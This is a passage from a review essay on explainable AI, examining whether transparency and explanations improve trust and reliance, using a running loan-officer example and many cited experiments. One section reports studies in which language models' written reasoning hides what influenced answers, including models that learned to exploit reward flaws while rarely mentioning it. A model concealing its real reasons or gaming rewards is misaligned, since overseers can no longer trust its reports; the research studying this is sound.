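The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the screen either showed its formula or hid it. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the four groups with a model also saw the same predictions, so those groups differed only in how the screen presented the model. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. On ten ordinary apartments, the average errors were:

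| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula shown | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula shown | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

The short visible formula made the model much easier to simulate, but it didn't make participants better at estimating prices. They estimated much better with a model than without one, though on average they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

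Participants also priced two apartments meant to test whether they would notice a large error by the model. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so the second and third added $700,000 to the model's price, which came to about $1.5 million. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for about $650,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. Here too, people who saw a formula estimated the price less accurately, and people with no model did best.

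To find the reason, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median. The results were much the same. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. The researchers suggested that the numbers on the screen might have distracted people from the odd layout, or that people who could simulate the model well might have become attached to the high price they had just guessed it would give.

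The fourth experiment, with 800 people, had no guessing step and warned half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible formula again made unwarned participants worse at correcting the model, but it made no significant difference for those who were warned. Because the effect appeared without any guessing, attachment to a guess can't fully explain it. Distraction looks more likely, though the researchers didn't measure attention directly. In Andrada and colleagues' terms, participants were looking into the model when they needed to see through it to the apartment.

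The participants were laypeople on a crowdwork site who received a flat fee, so a bad estimate did not reduce their pay. They worked with one linear model on one task, and professional valuers might well have noticed three bathrooms in a small apartment. The experiments still refute the general assumption that showing people how a model works will help them catch its mistakes. Seeing the formula did help the researchers, who chose their trick apartments after noticing that it put too much weight on bathrooms. They were looking for the model's weak points and had time to do so, while the participants were pricing apartments one after another.

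### Visibility without the power to act

Many calls for transparency have the political aim of making a system governable by letting people see how it works. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* lists ten ways in which this can fail. The most relevant here is that people may be able to see what a system does without anyone having the power to change it. Exposure changes an organisation's behaviour only if the organisation fears shame or some institution is ready to use the information. Otherwise the practice continues, and the people who can now see it may only become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, whose industry has so far withstood demands for openness.

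Suppose the bank's printed rule also subtracted points for certain postcodes. Applicants from those postcodes would know exactly why they scored badly. But if no law forbade the practice and no competitor offered better terms, the bank could ignore their complaints.

Some other failures concern how organisations release information. An organisation can bury what matters under a mass of records. What it publishes can also go out of date when it retrains the model. The ideal of transparency also relies on individuals to find and interpret the information. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of only inside it. For the bank, that would mean asking who chose the inputs, who set the threshold at 1.5 and who may override a score.

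One reply is that others can help the applicant. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions, a journalist can publish the comparison and a regulator can order the bank to stop. *Transparent to whom*, an article from 2018, similarly concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Eiband and colleagues found that researchers working on accountability, unlike most who work on explanation, expect third parties such as journalists to inform users about a system.

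On this view, someone must still have the power to act on what the bank reveals, but it need not be the applicant. This changes what the bank should reveal, and to whom. A regulator can use training data and approval rates by postcode, which would mean little to most applicants, and can examine them in confidence, so trade secrets are a weaker excuse for withholding them. (The discussion of contestation covers the legal duties to disclose.) But the applicant then depends on a regulator with enough staff and interest to look, and still doesn't know what happened in their own case. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that when governments use AI to decide on benefits or parking fines, transparency should help people understand the decisions made about them and shape the processes behind those decisions.

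### Showing how other people used the system

Information about how others have used a system can also help the people who work with it. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) proposed social transparency, in which a system shows, alongside its output, who used it before, what they did with its advice, when and why. They interviewed 29 users and practitioners about an imagined sales tool that recommends prices and shows how colleagues responded to earlier recommendations. The interviews suggested that such a record could help people judge when to trust the tool and learn about circumstances missing from the model's data.

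The record might show the loan officer that colleagues had overridden the score for eleven self-employed applicants, ten of whom repaid. A list of feature attributions can't provide this information, which would help the officer decide whether to send the next self-employed applicant's file to a senior colleague. Doctors and teachers similarly told Mansi and colleagues in later research that they wanted to know what other users had decided.

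But the interviews concerned a design, so they can't show that social transparency improves decisions. A record of outcomes can also mislead, because the bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If officers overrode the score only for the self-employed applicants who impressed them most, they can't infer much about other self-employed applicants from ten repayments out of eleven. Officers might also copy a senior colleague's mistake, or stop overriding scores because colleagues can see when they do. Unless the bank shares the record more widely, the system becomes more transparent to officers but not to applicants.

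### The written reasoning of language models

Large language models can explain their outputs in prose. If a loan officer gives one an applicant's file, it can write several paragraphs of reasoning before it recommends a decision. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

Prose can express things that simpler explanations can't. Sun illustrates this with a model that checks a claim against a piece of evidence. An explanation that highlights the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA" shows which words counted. It doesn't show that the model matched the "Rodney" in the claim to the "Rodney" in the evidence, whereas a sentence can say so. But the sentence is itself an output of the model, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the answer. Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting the model's decision process, which may give users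 unjustified confidence. (How such explanations affect people's reliance on advice is a separate question, taken up later.)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They biased the prompts given to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave other reasons for it in their written explanations. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. Only one of the 426 explanations the researchers checked mentioned the bias.

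Later models write long chains of thought because their developers trained them to reason before answering. Two papers from 2025 measured how often this text discloses an influence. Both used the same basic method. The researchers ask a question, ask it again with a hint added, and pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer. The disclosure rate is then

cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it ÷ all cases where the hint changed the answer.

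Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option D. When this cue changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found lower rates with a different set of hints: 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also trained models in environments where a flaw let them earn a high reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most environments they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

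The two figures for R1 show how much the rate depends on the hint and on what the researchers count as acknowledging it. Both papers tested models from early 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be read as describing current ones. The improvement on 2023 seems real, but even the higher rate gives users limited help. Suppose that a hint changes the answer in 200 of 1,000 cases, and that the reasoning never mentions the hint in the other 800. At a disclosure rate of 25%, 150 of the 200 affected answers come with reasoning that is silent about the hint. An officer who sees no mention of a hint then faces a risk of

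150 ÷ 950 ≈ 16%

that it changed the answer anyway, compared with 20% before reading anything. At a rate of 59%, the risk falls to about 9%. So an admission in the text is informative, but silence is weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the answer.

Hint tests may also understate how faithful a model's written reasoning is on hard problems. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the intermediate steps. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure faithfulness. Some measures change the text that the model reads, as the hint tests do, and others change the model's parameters to see whether a reasoning step mattered. Sun's 2026 thesis includes a framework for testing whether existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are reliable.

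### Whether people meet the same standard

Lipton remarks that people have none of his three forms of transparency either, and that they may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. A loan officer, for example, can't list the weights they gave to an applicant's income and manner of speaking. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI therefore apply a double standard. People justify decisions to one another by citing reasons and aims, without describing their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form, and that demanding to see a system's architecture sets a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

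This argument is persuasive about what the applicant needs, since applicants have little use for details of a system's architecture, but it is less persuasive as a reason to ask no more of AI systems than of people. One officer's prejudice affects only the applications that officer handles, and the applicant may meet a different officer next time, whereas a faulty model applies the same fault to every applicant, perhaps at several banks if they bought it from the same company. People also know roughly how other people go wrong, but that experience would not prepare them for the failures Lipton mentions, in which image classifiers go wrong after changes too small for a person to see.

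The results on language models create a further difficulty for Zerilli and colleagues. A chain of thought has the form they recommend, since it cites reasons and aims in ordinary language, but it can still leave out what decided the answer. Human explanations can do the same, as when the admissions officers spoke of "leadership". A bank can check a model, though, by running the same file twice and changing only the applicant's sex. It can't test a loan officer this way, because the officer will remember the first file.

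## Trust as an attitude towards a system

A loan officer who can't check the bank's model still has to decide whether to trust its scores. Research on that decision borrows its idea of trust from work on relations between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because they expect the other to do something that matters to them. This willingness doesn't depend on being able to monitor or control the other. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extends the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be an automated system, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

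On either definition, people can trust a system only if they have something to lose. Jacovi and Miller (2020) give the example of credit scoring in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve. But Jacovi and Miller count the applicant as trusting the model only if the applicant can choose whether to use it. An applicant with no other bank to go to is vulnerable, but not willingly. We can therefore infer little about the trust of applicants or patients from findings about loan officers or doctors.

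Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but the employees become less willing to bring it. People can cooperate without trust, for instance because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is the observable behaviour of following a system's advice. A bank officer may follow a score they distrust because the bank requires it, or trust the score and still have to check every file. Researchers therefore can't infer trust from behaviour alone, or behaviour from a questionnaire about trust. In a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Papenmeier found a mismatch between the trust people reported and the trust they showed in their behaviour.

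### When trust is warranted

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whether or not anyone trusts it. Jacovi and Miller define it relative to a "contract", a statement of what the system is supposed to do. The bank's model might be trustworthy for ranking salaried applicants by risk but not for treating men and women alike. Jacovi and Miller insist that researchers make the contract explicit, because an officer asked only "Do you trust the system?" could have either task in mind.

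They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it, so that a change in how well the system can keep the contract would change the trust. Suppose an officer trusts a model because its screens look polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both good screens and good models, so the two are correlated. But the officer would still trust the model if it got worse, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases by noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted. The officer's trust matches the model's quality only by chance, and it may no longer match after the bank retrains the model.

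Distrust can also be warranted, if the system's inability to keep the contract caused it. Distrust involves believing that the system may let the user down, not just lacking trust in it, so an officer who has never heard of the model neither trusts nor distrusts it.

Researchers can test whether trust meets the condition by measuring people's trust, changing how good the model is, and measuring trust again. For example, a bank could give its officers a test version that scores self-employed applicants at random. If the officers trusted this version as much as the original, something other than the quality of the scores would be sustaining their trust. Jacovi and Miller found little research that tried to separate warranted from unwarranted trust.

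They describe two ways people come to have warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a system reasons as the user thinks it should, much as patients trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's results, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Explanations mainly support intrinsic trust, and only if the user understands the system's true reasoning and already has a view about what good reasoning would be. Someone with no medical training could follow a short decision tree for choosing a drug and still have no idea whether the tree was a good one. Extrinsic trust requires less of the user, but it depends on whether the evaluation cases resemble those the system will handle later.

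### Raising trust or helping people decide whether to trust

Jacovi and Miller argue that explanations should increase trust in a trustworthy system and distrust in an untrustworthy one, always with respect to a stated contract, whereas papers on XAI commonly say that explanations should increase users' trust. They add that an explanation can make a system more useful without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model judges 80% of salaried applicants correctly but only 20% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large. Overall, the model is right half the time, which is no better than chance. An officer who learns about this pattern from an explanation can follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest.

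Atf and Lewis draw a similar contrast between trust enforcement and trust empowerment, labels they attribute to Dwyer. Trust enforcement means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, whereas trust empowerment means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide how far to trust it. Atf and Lewis also quote Rudin and colleagues, who favour models that are interpretable by design but say that such models do not necessarily create trust and may create distrust: "They simply allow users to discern whether to trust them." An explanation can therefore succeed by reducing trust. For example, a doctor who reads the pneumonia model and sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk should trust the model less.

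A small calculation shows how far the two aims can diverge. Suppose that half of the systems an organisation might use deserve trust, and that staff start out trusting any given system with a probability of 50%. One style of explanation raises this to 70% for every system, good or bad. The share of cases in which people have the right attitude was

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

before the explanations, and afterwards it is

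0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

Another style raises trust to 70% for the good systems and lowers it to 30% for the bad ones. People then have the right attitude 70% of the time, although average trust is still 50%. Measuring only average trust would suggest that the first style worked and the second had no effect.

### What ninety studies found

Average trust is nevertheless what most of the evidence describes. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. They found 1,305 records and kept 90 studies for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The correlation between explainability and trust came out at about 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two quantities have in common, so

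0.20² = 0.04,

and about 4% of the variation in trust goes with explainability.

The results also varied widely. Real differences between studies, rather than chance, account for about 78% of the variation in their results, as estimated by the I² statistic. Atf and Lewis put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. A bank that adds explanations to its scoring system might therefore find almost no link between explanations and trust or a fairly substantial one, and the average is little help in predicting which.

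A correlation doesn't show that the explanations produced the trust. People who already trust a system may judge its explanations more favorably, and careful developers may produce both better models and better explanations. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, which record what people say about a system. Atf and Lewis also distinguish enforced from empowered trust, but their definition of trust covers both, so the correlation can't show whether explanations raised trust in the systems that deserved it.

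The paper also has some inconsistencies. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the results section; "weak" is correct on the scale they use. They say they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They also report the main result twice, as 0.196 with a Z-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 17.1 and as 0.194 with a Z-value of 7.68. The confidence interval printed beside the second result is much too narrow for a Z-value of 7.68, but about right for 17.1. These inconsistencies don't change the estimate much, but they are a reason not to rely on its second decimal place.

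Other factors seem to affect people's trust more than explanations do. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculation had little influence on them. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large randomised experiments in which both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy laypeople observed affected their trust. Papenmeier likewise found that accuracy mattered more to trust than transparency did.

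### Trust among clinicians

The results from medicine look more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that analyse medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 reported that explanations increased it, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease.

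Such a count doesn't measure how large the increases were, and many of the studies were weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Twenty of the 51 only asked clinicians to rate explanations, with no comparison condition. In one survey, 97 clinicians gave high trust ratings to heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output. The survey had no comparison group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps were the reason for the high ratings.

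The better studies are less encouraging. The most rigorous experiment in the review randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanation methods, and those who saw counterfactual images trusted the system most. But the experiment had no group without explanations, and its participants were not experts. In another of the stronger studies, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, and the added detail had no significant effect on their trust.

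The only decrease in trust was among ten radiologists, who trusted a system for detecting prostate lesions less after they saw its attribution maps, because the maps located the lesions poorly. This is a failure if explanations are meant to raise trust. It could equally be a success if the maps correctly showed that the system was relying on the wrong parts of the image. But if the system was sound and the method that drew the maps was at fault, the radiologists lost trust in it without good reason. Their ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

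Ud Din and colleagues warn that gains in trust may not make patients safer. Only six of the studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and just two of those reported a benefit. (The effects on decisions belong with the discussion of reliance.)

Interviews give a better idea of how such trust forms. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. Using the records of four invented patients, the psychologists tried out a model that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient. The screen showed the probability for each treatment, the uncertainty of that estimate, and the questionnaire answers that counted for and against each prediction.

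Their trust developed in stages. They worked out what the model was doing, considered what could go wrong, and then decided on what terms they would use it. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not turn patients away or make a diagnosis. All five saw it as a serious limitation that the model couldn't read what patients had written in their own words. They had received no figures on its accuracy, and some said they would want such evidence before using it.

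The explanations sometimes gave the psychologists good reason to trust the system. One invented patient had low scores on every questionnaire, and the case puzzled several psychologists until the explanation pointed them to an answer they had missed, in which the patient reported a phobia. Agreement also built trust, but with less justification. "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," one psychologist said, before adding that both of them might be wrong. That worry was reasonable, because the developers had trained the model on treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for past patients. The model was therefore likely to agree with them even where they tend to make mistakes.

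### Empty explanations

People may also trust a system more because it gave them an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues at a library photocopier, in which researchers asked people in the queue to let them go first. When the researchers had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when given a reason that added no information, "because I have to make copies".

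Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with software. Thirty people used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants received no explanations, ten received placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten were told how the app supposedly used the mother's details and how certain each recommendation was. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm, so even the "real" explanations were made up.

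| Explanation | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The real explanations may have added something, since six people in that group agreed strongly that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group. But each group had only ten people, and Eiband and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance. On Jacovi and Miller's view, the study may not have measured trust at all, because a choice of lunch carries little risk. Eiband and colleagues are still right that researchers should add a placebic group, because comparing an explanation with no explanation can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of receiving one.

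Merely believing that an AI system is helping can affect what people report. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) falsely told participants that an AI system was adapting word puzzles to them. Participants expected to do better, and in one of the two experiments they also rated their performance more highly afterwards. Their error rates didn't change significantly.

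Explanations that don't make sense to people can also lower their trust in a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier whose explanations either did or didn't make sense to humans. Those who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, whatever accuracy they had observed. A sound model that uses unfamiliar cues may therefore lose trust it deserves.

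### Misleading explanations of a biased model

Empty explanations contain nothing false, but other explanations can mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation could hide what would have made people distrust a model. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

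They wrote the model as a list of readable rules so they could show it directly to some participants. Forty-one of the students then saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Outputs matching the model's | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
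| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The middle column gives each explanation's fidelity, the share of cases in which its rules produce the same output as the model. An explanation can have high fidelity but poor faithfulness. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone born abroad, and these are exactly the applicants with less than five years of local credit history. The explanation "the model refuses people with short credit histories" then matches every decision but is wrong about which feature the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani use a case like this, with two perfectly correlated features, to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. In real data the correlations are weaker, but other facts about a defendant can together act as a proxy for race.

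Each group had only about ten people, they were students rather than judges, and their answers affected no real defendants. Still, the gap between 9% and 88% is hard to attribute to chance. The model was the same throughout, so its trustworthiness can't explain the differences in trust. These differences appeared despite a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. Six other students could question the model interactively, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to show that interactive questioning solves the problem, but the result is what we would expect if people judge better when they can choose what to ask.

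In Papenmeier's study, by contrast, meaningful explanations failed to win people's trust for a bad classifier. The results probably differ because users can notice when a classifier keeps getting things wrong. The bail model was right about 83% of the time, and its fault lay in how it reached its outputs, which participants could learn about only from the explanation. If so, misleading explanations are most dangerous when a system has faults, such as discrimination, that users can't detect by watching it work.

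### The case for raising trust

There is still a serious argument for trying to raise trust. An unused system has no benefit, and people who reject good advice can harm themselves or others. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes London, a prominent critic of demands for explanation, who argues that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk, whether that model is a computer system or a human decision-maker. Distrust can have the same result, because a doctor who ignores an accurate system is choosing the less accurate alternative. A loan officer who does so may refuse self-employed applicants who would have repaid.

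How strong this argument is depends on how many systems deserve trust and on what mistakes cost. Let p be the share of systems that deserve trust, and let trusting a bad system do c times as much harm as distrusting a good one. An explanation that makes people more likely to trust every system, by the same amount, does more good than harm if

p ÷ (1 − p) > c.

If nine in ten systems deserve trust, increasing trust in all of them is worthwhile as long as trusting a bad system is less than nine times as harmful as distrusting a good one. That may well be true for film recommendations. If only half deserve trust, the increase is worthwhile only if trusting a bad system is less harmful than distrusting a good one, which is hard to believe for bail decisions or cancer diagnoses.

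The argument also assumes that explanations can overcome unjustified distrust, but there is little evidence that they can. In one study in the imaging review, 45 emergency doctors received an accurate model's predictions with heatmaps while treating real patients, and they didn't change their diagnoses. Distrust may not have been the reason, but the heatmaps evidently weren't enough to make the model useful. If an organisation knows that its system is good, it must have evidence, such as a trial on patients or applicants like its own. It can show that evidence to the people who have to use the system, as the Danish psychologists wanted. Their trust would then depend on how well the system performs, and they could lose it after a bad result.

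## Whether explanations help people rely on AI advice correctly

A loan officer may have good reason to trust the bank's model and still follow it when it is wrong about an applicant. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Supporters of explanations expect them to reduce both mistakes, because an officer who knows why the model refused an applicant should be able to tell whether the refusal was a mistake. Researchers can test this more directly than claims about trust, by comparing people's decisions with the correct answers.

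### Measuring appropriate reliance

The most common measure is the accuracy of people's final decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 16 of which used this measure. But accuracy doesn't show how a person reached a decision. An officer who approves an applicant in line with the score may have checked the score, copied it, or reached the same conclusion before seeing it.

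Ten of the 22 experiments dealt with this by using two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The ratios cover only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

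relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Someone who never follows it has the reverse.

Suppose that an officer decides 200 loan applications, first alone and then with the model's advice. The officer and the model are both right about 120 of them and both wrong about 20, and the officer keeps those answers. In another 40 cases the officer is first wrong and the model right, and in the last 20 it is the other way round. The officer alone would get 140 decisions right (70%), and the model alone 160 (80%). Now compare the officer's final decisions with and without explanations:

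| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer (RAIR) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Kept their own right answer (RSR) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Followed the model in these 60 cases | 36 (60%) | 46 (77%) |
| Right decisions overall | 160 of 200 (80%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

With explanations, the officer follows the model ten more times. Six of those switches correct a mistake and four introduce one, so accuracy rises by one point, but the officer catches four fewer of the model's errors. A bank that measured only accuracy would see the slight improvement and miss this loss. If it measured only reliance, it would think the explanations had worked very well.

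The effect on accuracy depends on who knows more. If the AI alone is right in *a* cases out of *n*, and the person alone in *b* cases, then

change in accuracy = (*a* × change in RAIR + *b* × change in RSR) ÷ *n*.

In this example, accuracy rises by (40 × 0.15 − 20 × 0.20) ÷ 200 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. If the officer were better than the model, with *a* = 20 and *b* = 40, the same changes in behaviour would lower accuracy by 2.5 points. An explanation that only makes people follow advice more often can therefore raise accuracy when the system is better than they are, without helping them recognise its mistakes.

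*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar trade-off among real participants. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The direction of these effects is much clearer than their size, because both ranges almost reach zero.

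The two ratios have limits of their own. They require people to answer before seeing the advice, but many loan officers see the score as soon as they open the file, and having to commit to an answer first may change how people treat advice. The ratios also depend on how each decision turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish this "outcome-graded" reliance from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the person's strategy was sensible. Suppose an officer knows that the model is right about 90% of salaried applicants and follows its score over a weak hunch about one of them. If the score is wrong, the officer's RSR falls, although the strategy was sensible. So nobody with limited information can expect to reach 100% on both ratios, and a low RSR doesn't by itself show that the officer was careless.

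### The average effect

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis, covering 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

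Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to factors that did matter, such as the type of task and the relative skill of person and machine. That recommendation is a little too strong, because their analysis compares experiments that differ in many other ways and had widely varying results, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

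Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, isolates the effect of explanations better. This meta-analysis covers 27 articles on tasks with two possible answers, and includes only experiments that assigned different people to different kinds of help. It makes two comparisons:

| Comparison | Participants | Standardised difference in performance | 95% confidence interval |
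|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a random person from the better group outscores a random person from the other group about 64% of the time. With a difference of 0.09, this happens between 52% and 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of the benefit in the first comparison must therefore come from the advice, not the explanations.

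Even the average of 0.09 may be too high. The difference was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation didn't account for the differences between studies either. The average was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these gaps could be due to chance.

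Reviews that count studies instead of averaging them also find mixed results. Raees and Papangelis classified the effect of experimental changes, including explanations, as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Feature-based and example-based explanations were among the changes without a clear effect. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved performance, five found that they did, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more of the AI's incorrect recommendations.

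These reviews mostly cover research done under conditions unlike those in banks or hospitals. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and the AI was simulated in seven. Only two of the 45 medical studies took place in a real clinic. The average effect of explanations can also be near zero when they help a lot in one setting and do harm in another, as individual experiments suggest.

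### Experiments without a gain

The clearest way to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice is to show them one after the other. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 people who solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a heatmap or an explanation written by a language model. They earned more for correct answers.

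Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's choice, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the choice. The explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without improving their accuracy.

A follow-up with 100 people compared different kinds of help on harder puzzles, where the AI was right 60% of the time. People working alone solved 24.6%, and those with AI advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between the kinds of help. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probability for each answer corrected 37.5%. This difference was just short of statistical significance. The two groups also saw predictions from different models, so the explanation may not be the cause.

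A further worry is that a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three groups also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

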